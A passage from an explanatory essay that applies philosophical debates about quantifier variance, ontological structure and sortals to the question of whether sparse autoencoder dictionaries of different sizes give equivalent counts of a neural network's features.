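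Usage may not settle every case. Sud and Manley point out that people who accept ordinary objects might retract some of their claims when they hear a principle that also seems obvious, such as that two things can't occupy exactly the same space. If their habits of usage conflict, "there is" may have no fully definite meaning in English, and "How many objects are there?" would have no definite answer until someone chose a more precise meaning.

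### Why variance doesn't mean that people create objects

If we all started speaking Smallish tomorrow, the sentence "there are no tables" would become true because its meaning would have changed. No table would disappear, and in the language we speak now, it would still be correct to say that there were tables. Sud and Manley call the conclusion that tables would disappear a use-mention error, a confusion of a claim about words with a claim made by using them.

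Hirsch and Warren draw an analogy with planets, which people didn't create by inventing the concept of a planet. Similarly, quantifier variance concerns our concept of existence and has no consequences for whether stars or rocks depend on us.

Variantists also accept that a question can have an answer even if nobody could ever find it. Two people might disagree about what someone ate for breakfast a thousand years ago, with no evidence left to settle it. Their dispute would still be real, because their claims would be true in different possible situations. The dispute between universalists and nihilists, by contrast, is shallow because the claims each side makes in its own language are true in the same situations.

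### The collapse argument

In 1982 the logician J. H. Harris showed that if two symbols in one language both obey the introduction and elimination rules, they are logically equivalent. Several philosophers have since turned this result against quantifier variance. Write ∃_B for the Biglish "there is" and ∃_S for the Smallish one, and suppose both obey the usual rules:

1. ∃_B x Chair(x): there is a chair, in the Biglish sense.
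2. Chair(a): call one such chair "a".
3. ∃_S x Chair(x): there is a chair, in the Smallish sense (introduction rule for ∃_S).
4. Line 3 doesn't mention a, so it follows from line 1 alone (elimination rule for ∃_B).

The same steps lead from ∃_S to ∃_B, so the two quantifiers always agree. This contradicts the assumption that line 1 is true and line 3 false, and it means the quantifiers don't differ in meaning as supposed.

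Warren replies that the argument moves illegitimately between languages. Line 1 belongs to Biglish and line 3 to Smallish. A Smallish speaker can admit that "a is a chair" is true in Biglish without admitting that a is a chair. He and Hirsch imagine a language just like English except that its speakers call sharks "dogs". "Dogs live in the water" is true in that language, but this doesn't mean that dogs live in the water.

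Opponents can respond by combining the two languages. Rossberg argues that Hirsch's own claims commit him to this. Hirsch says that English speakers can learn the meanings of unfamiliar quantifiers from examples, and that the logical rules stay the same. Someone who has learned a second "there is" would then have both in one language. One of Hirsch's examples, which Rossberg calls a "shmree", is an object that consists of a whole tree by day and only its trunk by night. An English speaker who has learned the new quantifier should say that there are shmrees in the new sense but not in the ordinary sense, yet the derivation shows that he can't consistently say both.

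Sud and Manley explain how a variantist could resist the argument. Suppose we add Biglish names, such as "a" for a chair, to Smallish. If the Smallish introduction rule applies to these names, "there is a chair" becomes true, and ∃_S changes meaning. To preserve its meaning, we have to restrict the rule. One restriction, which the philosopher Jason Turner proposed in defence of a different view, lets us infer "there is an F" from "a is F" only if we also know that something is identical to a. Smallish speakers deny this when "a" names a chair, so the step to line 3 fails.

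Rossberg objects that logical rules should apply to whatever vocabulary we add. He also argues that if each quantifier worked only with its own names, we could define a "super-quantifier" that covered all of them, and it would look like the real "there is". Eklund likewise finds it natural to expect that if two meanings are possible, one language can contain both, although he thinks this is far from obviously true. The collapse result shows that nobody can merge the two languages and keep both quantifiers, a shared list of names and the full rules, but it doesn't rule out two separate languages. Putnam's logician, who treats both languages as her own, can still speak each as long as she keeps them apart.

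### Dorr's version and Sider's answer

In 2014 Cian Dorr developed a version of the argument that compares the meanings of the two quantifiers from within a single language, so it doesn't need a combined language. Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, sets out Dorr's argument and answers it on the variantists' behalf, although he rejects strong variance himself.

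The argument treats the meaning of a predicate as a concept and the meaning of a sentence as a proposition. A quantifier's meaning is a function that turns concepts into propositions. For example, the English "something" turns the concept of being a chair into the proposition that something is a chair. For any proposition p, let Exp(p) be the concept of being such that p is true. If p is true, everything falls under this concept, and if p is false, nothing does. The two rules then become conditions on a quantifier meaning Q:

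- **Introduction.** Every concept c entails Exp(Q(c)).
- **Elimination.** If c entails Exp(p), then Q(c) entails p.

Let S be the meaning of "something" in Smallish and B its meaning in Biglish, and suppose each meets both conditions. By the introduction condition for S, c entails Exp(S(c)). By the elimination condition for B, with S(c) as the proposition p, B(c) entails S(c). Swapping B and S shows that S(c) also entails B(c). So "something is a chair" would be true in exactly the same situations in both languages, which contradicts quantifier variance. Warren's reply doesn't help here, because the argument doesn't use a sentence of one language as a premise in the other.

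Sider's answer depends on what "entails" means. On one definition, being a dog entails being an animal because, necessarily, everything that is a dog is an animal. This definition contains the quantifier "everything", so "entails" would vary in meaning between Smallish and Biglish, as the quantifiers do. Each quantifier would meet the two conditions as its own speakers understand them, but it would no longer follow that both meet them in the same sense, as the argument requires.

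Dorr's argument is better if "entails" means the same in every language. In that case, Sider says, the Smallish quantifier doesn't meet the introduction condition. Biglish speakers can point to a chair and truly say that it is not such that S(chair), because S(chair) is false. They can conclude that the concept of being a chair doesn't entail Exp(S(chair)). If "entails" and the names of these concepts mean the same in both languages, this conclusion is true in Smallish too. (Sider's own example is a language whose speakers also accept living things, but the reasoning is the same.)

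This seems to give up the claim that both quantifiers obey the usual rules. Rossberg had warned that without that claim, Hirsch couldn't explain how we recognise an unfamiliar expression as a quantifier. But Sider points out that people reason with sentences and names, not with bare concepts. Smallish speakers infer "something is F" whenever they accept "a is F", and they never accept "a is a chair". All of this fits a weaker introduction rule that covers only the things they say exist, which makes their "something" similar enough to count as a quantifier.

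The answer seems to make the largest language special after all. If we extend Biglish so that every portion of reality counts as an object, its quantifier meets both conditions in full, and by Dorr's proof no quantifier with a different meaning can do so. Sider replies that its speakers have a logical advantage, because their quantifier is sensitive to every difference in how matter is arranged. It doesn't follow that their quantifier best reflects what really exists. A strong variantist can accept this distinction, but it makes the view less egalitarian than it first appears.

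The argument may not apply to some other kinds of object. Mathematicians can introduce directions by saying that two lines have the same direction if they are parallel, and numbers by saying that two collections have the same number if their members pair off one to one. Whether any direction is identical to a number seems a misguided question, but it would have an answer if the languages of directions and numbers shared one fixed stock of concepts. Sider suggests that in such cases each language may have its own concepts. A quantifier meaning from one language would then not apply to concepts from the other, so Dorr's comparison would be impossible.

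### The Tarskian argument

John Hawthorne and Matti Eklund developed another argument, based on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. On this account, "a is a table" is true if "a" refers to one of the things that "table" applies to. Suppose a Biglish speaker names a table "a". A Smallish speaker who accepts quantifier variance wants to say that "a is a table" is true in Biglish, although there are no tables. But if the sentence is true on Tarski's account, there must be something that "a" refers to, and the only suitable candidate is a table.

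Hirsch and Warren's version of the argument, as Eklund reports it, has three premises:

1. We can recognise that Biglish is a possible language.
2. We can recognise that a language is possible only if we can give a Tarskian account of it in our own language.
3. Nobody can give a Tarskian account of Biglish in Smallish.

It follows that we don't speak Smallish. This alone doesn't threaten quantifier variance, since Hirsch doesn't think that English is Smallish either. But if the argument works, it also shows that we can never recognise a language whose speakers accept more objects than we do, and modest variance often requires us to recognise such a language.

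One reply is to reject the second premise. According to Sud and Manley, a Smallish speaker needs to accept only that names in true sentences of her own language refer. In *NeoFregeanism and Quantifier Variance*, Sider (2007) argues that names and quantifiers vary together, so the Smallish speaker should deny that the Biglish "a" is a name in her sense of "name". She can say that it stands for several particles at once, and that "a is a table" is true because those particles are arranged in the shape of a table. Her account may be complicated, but that is no reason to think Biglish is impossible.

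Hirsch and Warren also reject the third premise. They use set theory to give a Tarskian account of Biglish that Smallish speakers can accept. In a simplified version for Putnam's world, names of sums refer to sets, so "x₁ + x₂" refers to {x₁, x₂}, and "is partly red" applies to any set with a red member. Three individuals form seven non-empty sets, so "there are exactly seven objects" is true on this account. Smallish speakers can accept these sets because they deny only that there are composite material objects.

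Eklund replies that this misses the point. A Smallish speaker who interprets Biglish this way takes its speakers to be talking about sets, which she already believes in. She makes sense of Biglish only by treating its speakers as accepting nothing beyond what she accepts. Universalists would also deny that they mean sets when they talk about tables.

Hirsch and Warren respond that the account doesn't have to capture what Biglish speakers mean by "refers". If the two languages have different concepts of existence, they also have different concepts of reference, and a Biglish speaker can truly say "'table' refers to tables". To recognise Biglish as a possible language, a Smallish speaker needs to know only when its sentences are true.

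This answers the argument, but it raises doubts about whether "quantifier variance" is the right name. In Smallish terms, the Biglish "there is" works like a plural expression or a way of talking about sets, so it may not be a quantifier. Eklund distinguishes the claim that there are languages in which each side speaks truly from the claim that both sides have genuine, unrestricted quantifiers. The collapse and Tarskian arguments mainly threaten the second claim. He is now inclined to think this doesn't matter, because we could describe the world equally well in a language with no word for existence, and that wouldn't make questions about what exists any deeper. Sud and Manley similarly think that the worry about ontological debates survives even if the name is wrong.

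### Sider's realism about structure

Sider accepts that universalists and nihilists could each speak truly in their own language, but he thinks one language could still be better. He argues that the world has an objective structure and that good descriptions match it.

Sider illustrates this with an imaginary world that is completely solid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Someone could ignore the boundary between red and blue, divide this world along a different plane, and use new words for the two sides. Everything she said in those terms could be true, but she would miss the most important division. Similarly, we could invent a word that applies to electrons, buildings and dinner jackets, and make many true statements with it, but physicists who used it in place of "electron" would understand the world less well. Following a long tradition, he says that "electron" "carves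 at the joints" and the invented word doesn't.

These examples show why Sider wants more than facts that are independent of human minds. The electrons, buildings and dinner jackets would have existed without us, and would have fallen under the invented word's definition. If every way of grouping things were equally good, we could still discover true statements, but there would be no right way to understand the world.

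Sider extends this idea from words such as "electron" to "there is". He thinks one meaning of "there is" fits the world's structure best. His main evidence is that quantifiers are indispensable in everyday thought and in science. We have reason to think "electron" matches something real because physicists' best theories rely on it, and the same theories rely on "there is".

If Sider is right, a dispute can be deep even when both sides speak truly. Suppose charity makes the Polish logician's "there are seven objects" true in his language and Carnap's "there are three" true in his own. We can still ask which of them uses the meaning of "there is" that best matches the world. To make this question easier to ask, Sider proposes Ontologese, a language like English except that "there is" has the best-matching meaning, whatever that turns out to be. The count of objects given in Ontologese would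 be correct in a sense in which no other count is. Sider leans towards nihilism, which would favour Carnap's answer of three.

### Hirsch's response

Hirsch agrees that some predicates match the world's structure better than others, but he denies that this is true of quantifiers. He also doubts that philosophers can speak Ontologese just by deciding to. In a 2008 paper, quoted at length in Sider's *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese* (2014), Hirsch imagines a man who moves to Israel and announces that he will speak the world's oldest language. If the man sounds exactly as if he is speaking Hebrew, he is speaking Hebrew. Likewise, if one philosopher talks like a universalist and another like a nihilist, then on a charitable interpretation they are speaking different languages, whatever they intend.

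Sider answers that people can set aside part of a word's ordinary use. Physicists who want "simultaneous" to fit the facts about time might agree to use it without assuming that two events simultaneous with a third are simultaneous with each other, even if the ordinary meaning guarantees this. Philosophers could likewise treat "there is" as a theoretical term for whatever part of the world's structure is closest to its ordinary use.

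Hirsch has a further argument, which is meant to show that speakers of different languages can't even agree on what "matches the world's structure" means. Suppose we speak ordinary English, in which it is false that there are scattered objects such as the sum of a nose and a building:

1. There are no scattered objects.
2. If the existence of a scattered object were part of the world's structure, there would be one.
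3. So the existence of a scattered object is not part of the world's structure.
4. "There is a scattered object" is true in Biglish.
5. If Biglish matched the world's structure, the existence of a scattered object would be part of that structure.
6. So Biglish doesn't match the world's structure.

English speakers could thus reject Biglish without looking at the world. Biglish speakers would not accept the first step, so they could truly say in their own language that Biglish matches. Sider's instruction to speak the best-matching language would then mean different things to the two groups, and it couldn't get them to use "there is" the same way.

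Sider replies that "the existence of a scattered object is part of the world's structure" is ambiguous, and that each reading makes one step of the argument false. The claim could mean that the fact an English speaker expresses with "there is a scattered object" belongs to the structure. Step 5 is then false, because Biglish could match the structure while the English sentence is false. The claim could instead mean that the sentence "there is a scattered object" is true in whichever language matches the structure. Step 2 is then false, because that language might not be English.

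This defeats the argument if "matches the world's structure" means the same thing in every language. Sider thinks it does, because he regards it as another theoretical term, which picks out a real feature of the world if there is one. He calls that "a big if". He also says his aim is to give realists a stable position, not to persuade Hirsch. He gives no independent reason here to believe that quantifiers can match or fail to match the world.

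Hirsch and Warren pose a dilemma for anyone who adds an expression such as "in reality" to the debate. If sentences with "in reality" have clear truth conditions, we can interpret universalists and nihilists as using the expression differently, so that both still speak truly. If they don't, it is unclear what the two sides are disagreeing about. Sider would reject the first option, because he thinks charity has much less influence on what theoretical terms mean. But that requires a real feature of the world for the term to pick out, and Hirsch denies that there is one.

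Even if the world has such structure, it may be hard to tell which quantifier matches it. Sud and Manley suggest that several meanings of "there is" could match equally well, or that the best theory might use no quantifiers at all. The success of science is no reason to prefer Smallish or Biglish, because physicists could state their theories in either, and both contain a "there is". A realist has to appeal to considerations such as simplicity, which may be only a reason to choose a language.

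## Are dictionaries of different sizes equivalent descriptions?

Strong quantifier variance applies only to equivalent languages, which can state all the same facts. We can apply this test to SAEs by treating each dictionary as a small language whose sentences state which latents are active on an input, and how strongly. Two dictionaries are equivalent if the latent activations in either one determine those in the other. Hirsch and Warren wrote about languages, and the researchers who compared SAEs did not use their test, so the small dictionaries and translations below are this report's own application of it unless a source is named.

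### Three latents or seven

The closest analogue of Putnam's world is a network with three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are at right angles. One dictionary has a latent for each direction. The other adds their sums:

d₁, d₂, d₃, d₁ + d₂, d₁ + d₃, d₂ + d₃, d₁ + d₂ + d₃

Translating from seven latents into three is easy. The score for each direction in the small dictionary is the total of the scores for the latents that contain it. For example, four latents contain d₁, so its score is the total of their four scores.

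Converting the three scores into seven is harder, because the larger dictionary has many ways to describe the same vector. If all three features are present at strength 1, the latent for the whole sum can fire, or the three simple latents, or d₁ + d₂ together with d₃. The three pair latents can also fire at one half each. All of these combinations rebuild the vector perfectly, so the three scores don't determine the seven without a rule for which latents fire.

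The training penalty can supply the rule, but the rule then depends on which penalty we use. Suppose an input's features have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three exact descriptions of this input. The last column gives the L1 penalty after we scale every direction to length 1.

| Description | Active latents | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × d₁, 2 × d₂, 1 × d₃ | 3 | 6.00 |
| 2 × (d₁ + d₂), 1 × (d₁ + d₃) | 2 | 4.24 |
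| 1 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), 1 × (d₁ + d₂), 1 × d₁ | 3 | 4.15 |

A penalty on the number of active latents favours the second description, and the L1 penalty favours the third. Counting active latents sometimes leaves a tie, as it does for strengths 5, 2 and 1, but the L1 penalty always selects a single description and makes the two dictionaries equivalent.

The rule also changes what a latent means. In the small dictionary, "d₁ is active" means the first feature is present, but in the large one, under the L1 rule, it means the first feature is stronger than both others. This resembles Hirsch's claim that "there is" changes meaning between languages. As in Putnam's world, though, one list contains the other, which is a reason to prefer the shorter one.

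### General latents cover alternatives

Feature splitting doesn't follow this pattern. A latent for "the" in mathematics fires on "the" in any branch, such as topology or analysis. A mereological sum needs all its parts, so if the latents for individual branches were parts of the general latent in that sense, the general latent would fire only on a word that belonged to every branch at once.

A dictionary's list of directions doesn't show whether a latent fires on either of two features or only when both are present. A latent that points halfway between d₁ and d₂, in both the encoder and the decoder, has a raw score of 0.71 when one of the two features is present at strength 1, and 1.41 when both are. It fires on either feature if its offset is zero, but only when both are present if its offset is −1.

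A general latent covers several more specific alternatives, so we can translate from the larger dictionary to the smaller one but not back. If the latent for "the" in topology is active, we can infer "the" in mathematics, but we can't infer the branch of mathematics from the general latent. The smaller dictionary is less informative, but its descriptions don't conflict with those of the larger one. This is what Putnam called conceptual pluralism, which doesn't amount to conceptual relativity.

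The coarser description can also be a worse explanation. Bricken and colleagues found latents in their small dictionaries that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled them, because the model could have got the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the predictions. These differences, which the single "P" latent had obscured, explained why the layer represented "P" at all.

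### Six latents or nine

Coloured shapes come closer to conceptual relativity. Return to Leask and colleagues' dictionaries of six simple latents and nine composed ones. Suppose that every input contains exactly one object, and that the network represents it by adding the direction for its colour to the direction for its shape. The translations are then simple:

- "Blue" is active in the small dictionary when "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle" is active in the large one.
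- "Blue square" is active in the large dictionary when "blue" and "square" are both active in the small one.

No information is lost in translating between the two dictionaries. We can picture the nine combinations as points in a three-by-three grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The six simple latents are the grid's lines. Each line is a set of three points, and each point is where two lines cross. As in the geometry with four points and six lines, neither list contains the other. Neither dictionary is clearly more concise overall, since six latents make a shorter dictionary but nine make shorter descriptions of each input.

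The equivalence fails when an input contains two objects. Write b and r for the directions of blue and red, and s and c for square and circle. If the network adds everything together, a blue square with a red circle gives the same vector as a blue circle with a red square:

(b + s) + (r + c) = (b + c) + (r + s)

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the "superposition catastrophe", and illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear. ("Superposition" here just means adding patterns together.)

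The nine-latent dictionary seems to have the latents needed to tell these scenes apart, but it can't do so. The encoder described earlier gives all four combinations of blue or red with square or circle the same score, √2. It therefore activates four latents for two objects, and the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. A different encoder could pick one pair of latents, but the choice would be arbitrary.

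### Binding information

The problem of representing which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a way to measure how far a network has solved it. They distinguish a scene's feature code, F, which lists the features present, from its object code, O, which lists the objects. The object code always determines the feature code, but the reverse isn't true. If Z is the network's representation, the information it carries about objects beyond the list of features is:

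I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I(O; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces our uncertainty about O.

The coloured shapes form 36 possible pairs of different objects. If the pairs are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits. In 18 of them, the objects differ in both colour and shape, and each of these pairs has the same feature code as one other. The feature code therefore leaves one bit undecided half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. If a network only adds directions, its activation vector lacks this information too. An SAE computes its scores from that vector, so it cannot recover the missing information, however many latents its dictionary has.

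The nine-latent dictionary therefore adds information only if the network has directions specific to the combinations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could do more than add feature vectors together. It could store the first and second objects in separate "slots" by applying a different transformation to each. Every feature would then have two directions, making twelve for the coloured shapes. Alternatively, it could multiply each entry of the colour vector by each entry of the shape vector, which would give each of the nine combinations its own direction. The same colours and shapes could thus take six, nine or twelve directions, depending on how the network works and not on which dictionary the researcher chose.

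The difference also affects what the rest of the network can do. Olah (2023) explains in *Distributed Representations* that if each combination has its own neuron, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles but ignore black triangles and white circles. This is impossible with separate neurons for colours and shapes, because the weighted sums for the first two objects always add up to the same total as those for the other two. Olah also warns that a linear probe could detect "red" in a network that has only neurons for combinations, by adding up the red ones, so finding "red" with a probe doesn't show that the network has a separate feature for it.

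Evidence from image models is mixed. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three models that process images and text. Two vectors were more similar if they shared a colour or a shape, whichever colour or shape it was. A single colour vector could also change the colour a model perceived, whatever the object's shape. Both results suggest that colour and shape have separate directions, but they don't rule out an extra part specific to each combination. If these extra parts were unrelated to each other, the similarities would show the same pattern.

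Huang and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch and another summarising the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. Most SAEs process one activation vector at a time, so they could miss information that the network spreads over several, and a larger dictionary would not recover it.

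### "The" in physics

Bricken and colleagues gave the most developed argument that language models have combination-specific features, using the example of "the" in physics. A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. If "the" and physics have separate directions, their effects on the logits add up.

Suppose the model should raise the logit for "Lagrangian", a term from physics, by 0 after "the" in other subjects, by 1 after other words in physics, and by 4 after "the" in physics. The first two values require "the" to contribute 0 and physics to contribute 1. Together, these contributions raise the logit by only 1 after "the" in physics. A separate direction for the combination can supply the missing 3.

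If the model has a direction for "the" in physics, a dictionary with only "the" and "physics" leaves out something the model uses. If it doesn't, a latent for "the" in physics is a composed latent, like "blue square". Bricken and colleagues thought the first possibility was probably true to some extent.

Their argument shows that the model would benefit from such a direction, but doesn't show that it has one. It also works best for the one-layer model they studied, where the activation vectors act almost directly on the logits. In a deeper network, one layer could represent "the" and physics separately, and a later layer could combine them. The number of directions would then differ between layers of the same network.

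We could look for the direction by comparing four average activation vectors:

("the" in physics) − ("the" elsewhere) − (other words in physics) + (other words elsewhere)

If the network only adds the separate contributions, they cancel and the result is zero. Any remainder is specific to the combination. So, at least here, whether the finer dictionary only redescribes the same facts is an empirical question about the network.

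### Larger SAEs carry more information

Real SAEs of different sizes fail the equivalence test. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries of 12,288 and 98,304 latents can be compared fairly because both have an L0 of 43.9, and the larger one's error is 22% lower. The researchers also replaced GPT-2's activation vectors with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. They used a scale where 0 is the result of setting the vectors to zero and 1 is the unaltered model. The smaller SAE scored 0.971 and the larger one 0.980, so the larger one's shortfall from the unaltered model was almost a third smaller.

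Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of information, since a better decoder might recover more from the same scores. But the smaller SAEs also lack latents for whole topics, such as "make sure", and a better decoder could not fully make up for that. Translating from the larger SAE to the smaller one is easier, because we can feed the larger SAE's reconstruction into the smaller SAE's encoder and get roughly the scores that encoder would have given for the original vector.

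Strong quantifier variance therefore gives no reason to think these dictionaries are equally good. By Hirsch and Warren's standard, a language that can express more may be better, so the larger dictionary is the better description of the activation vectors. But some of its extra accuracy may come from fitting more latents to the same manifold, so its size may not be closer to the number of features.

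### Dictionaries matched for information

A defender of conceptual relativity could say that we should compare only dictionaries that carry the same information. Researchers can come close to matching the information, because a small dictionary can make up for its size by having more latents active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary at 16,384 latents and raised the number active on each token from 32 to 80, the variance explained rose from 86.2% to 90.2%.

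Two dictionaries can have the same average error but capture different information. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, which vary independently and by the same amount. One dictionary rebuilds only the first entry, and another rebuilds only the second. Their average errors are equal, but we can't learn anything about one dictionary's scores from the other's. Two dictionaries are equivalent only if we can predict each one's scores from the other's.

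If both dictionaries rebuilt every vector perfectly, they would pass this test automatically, because we could compute the activation vector from one dictionary's scores and run the other's encoder on it to get the other's scores. But the neurons, whose values are the activation vector, would also pass, and so would an absurd dictionary with a separate latent for every possible vector. If equivalence were enough to make two counts equally correct, a layer of 512 neurons would have both 512 features and as many features as there are possible activation vectors.

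Putnam's condition on content helps exclude a dictionary with one latent per vector, because equivalent descriptions must also explain equally well and such a dictionary explains nothing. But applying this condition takes more than comparing reconstruction errors. Two dictionaries could reconstruct the same vectors equally well while only one matched the directions that later layers use, and the reconstruction error would not show which one.

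A continuous feature is the best case for conceptual relativity about number. Dictionaries of four and eight evenly spaced directions can both rebuild a circle exactly, so each dictionary's scores can be computed from the other's. If the network uses only the position on the circle, there seems to be no fact that makes either four or eight the correct number of features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that something similar can happen in practice. They found curved arrangements, or manifolds, for ages, temperatures, days and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can "capture" a manifold with a few latents that work together across all of it, or "tile" it with many latents that each cover a small region. Both can give good reconstructions. The SAEs they studied mixed the two, which the researchers call "dilution".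 These SAEs split some regions more finely than necessary and used several redundant latents for others, so real dictionaries are messier than the example of the circle with four or eight directions.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

SAEs trained from different random seeds are closer to equivalent, because they are the same size and usually have similar errors. In this literature, Bhalla and colleagues come closest to Putnam's claim. They argue that the same manifold can have several equivalent descriptions, so SAEs with different starting weights may find "different but equally valid decompositions".

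This could happen with two dictionaries in a plane, for example. One has three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other has the same three turned by 60°. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. But the closest directions across the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries have no latents in common. The point (1, 0) activates a single latent in the first dictionary and a combination of two in the second.

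Each of these dictionaries gives a different set of three features. That is still a kind of conceptual relativity, but it doesn't explain why the number of features changes with dictionary size.

Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents seem to be partly of this kind. Besides sharing a region across seeds, their directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions alone. It worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds, although the individual latents were different. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises from a different division of the same region.

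Some of the disagreement plainly comes from missing information, as with Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in court citations. They attribute this to the training loss having many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve), with different starting weights leading to different ones. Two such solutions can be about equally good overall and still leave out different information.

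Even a perfect translation between two divisions wouldn't show that they are equally correct. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs divided the plane of 20 artificial features in different ways. The researchers then took inputs where only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the stable latents' contributions, and grouped the inputs by what remained. This partly recovered the original features, so the data contained evidence for the correct division even though the SAEs had not found it. Dictionaries that can express the same vectors may still differ in how well they fit the vectors that occur.

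### How much of the size effect is conceptual relativity?

Missing information explains most of the difference in the one case we can roughly quantify. In Bussmann and Leask's test of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 909 of the larger one's 1,536 latents (59%) carried information that the smaller one lacked. The other 627 (41%) are the main candidates for a difference in description alone. That count is probably an overestimate, because a latent that raises the error by repeating old information can still add some new detail. The share of latents that differ only in description could be larger in bigger dictionaries, where each doubling reduces the error by less.

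Part of the remainder is pluralism of detail. We can count one latent for "the" in mathematics or one for each branch, depending on how much detail we want, and the two counts don't conflict. These splits often also add information, so the 41% doesn't measure them separately.

Putnam's conceptual relativity applies to the two remaining cases. The first is composed latents in a network that only adds, on inputs that need no binding. The second is manifolds that dictionaries of different sizes reconstruct equally well. A realist about features can accept the translations between these dictionaries and still hold that one dictionary matches the parts the network uses. For blue squares, she could point to six directions that later layers read separately. For a circle, she would probably have to say that the network has one feature, the circle itself, and that neither four nor eight is the number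 of features.

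## Counting features requires a rule for what counts as one

Researchers who report different numbers of features may mean different things by "feature". If so, we don't need a theory about "there is" to explain why their counts differ. We can check by asking whether each side accepts that the other's items exist. Antipode denies that there are any sums, but a researcher with a small dictionary has no reason to deny that activation space contains all the directions in a larger one, since they are there whether or not an SAE has learned them. The researchers can only disagree about which directions to call features.

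### One pack or fifty-two cards

In 1884 the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that we can't count things until we know what kind of thing we are counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* describes his example of a pile that can be counted as one pack or as 52 cards. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card on this table", and not to the pile. The number zero supports this conclusion, because when the table is empty there is no pile, but the concept still exists and nothing falls under it.

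The answers "1 deck" and "52 cards" don't conflict, but anyone who says there are 51 cards has miscounted. Some differences between dictionaries look like this. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of about 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. We can count San Francisco as one broad topic or as eleven narrow ones.

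Philosophers call count nouns such as "card" and "pack" sortals. Peter Strawson, who revived the term in 1959, held that a sortal supplies a rule for counting the things it applies to and for deciding when one is the same as another. "Red" is not a sortal, and most philosophers would say that "thing" and "object" are not sortals either.

Thomasson, in *Answerable and Unanswerable Questions*, a chapter of the collection *Metametaphysics* (2009), describes two rules that we learn when we learn a sortal. We learn application conditions, which determine when the word applies, and coapplication conditions, which determine when we can apply it again to the same thing. Counting books requires both. A shelf with two copies of *Emma* holds two books if we mean copies, but only one if we mean literary works.

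Without such rules, a question can be what Thomasson calls unanswerable, meaning that no direct answer is true or false. She invents the word "fillow" and asks whether a fillow would survive being melted down. It would if "fillow" means a quantity of copper, but not if it means a sculpture. Studying the copper can't answer the question until someone settles what the word means.

"Thing" often works in everyday life because the context supplies a rule for what counts as one. Someone who says there is something in her eye is right if it turns out to be an eyelash, but someone who says there is something in the fridge is wrong if it contains only an eyelash. A child's dinner set counts as one thing in the shop but as five in the sink. Philosophers who ask how many things there are want to use "thing" without any such rule, and Thomasson argues that their claims then have no truth value that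 anyone could determine. On her view, Putnam's question of how many objects there are has no answer until someone supplies a sortal, such as "individual", which gives the answer three.

A quantifier variantist can reply that supplying a sortal doesn't end the dispute. If we ask how many mereological sums of two or more individuals there are, the Polish logician says four and Antipode says none, although they agree about what a sum would be. In the card case, by contrast, everybody accepts that both the cards and the pack exist.

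Thomasson answers with the example of tables. Philosophers who deny that there are tables accept that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table and that people eat dinner on them. In ordinary English that is enough for "table" to apply, so there are tables. If these philosophers object that the particles don't make up any one thing, they are again using "thing" without a rule for what counts as one. But her argument assumes that there is a table whenever the conditions for applying "table" are met, and a variantist can say that "there is" works this way in English but not in Smallish. The sortal diagnosis therefore doesn't replace quantifier variance in Putnam's case, but it seems to be enough for features, because researchers with different dictionaries don't disagree about which directions exist.

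### What researchers call a feature

Researchers use "feature" for several kinds of thing, although it is a count noun and so looks like a sortal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four: single neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary entries, and nodes of a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces some behaviour. They themselves call any subspace of activation space a feature, meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, and they treat whether a given subspace means anything as a question to settle by experiment.

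Other recent papers also differ on what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of an SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word for any representation in the model that corresponds to a concept people can understand, so manifolds can also be features.

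All of these are parts of the network or of an SAE, not properties of the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that some papers switch between these two meanings of "feature". Elhage and colleagues usually meant something the network detects, such as a dog's snout, but they also used the word for curve detectors, which are parts of the network. The essay recommends philosophers' distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory they show is the content.

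The next table applies these meanings to the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied.

| Meaning of "feature" | Number in the layer |
|---|---|
| Neuron | 512 |
| Subspace | Infinitely many |
| Dictionary entry | 512 to 131,072, depending on the SAE |
| Circuit node | Depends on the behaviour under study |
| Representation of a human concept | Depends on which concepts people have |
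| Property of the input that the network represents | Depends on how finely we divide properties |

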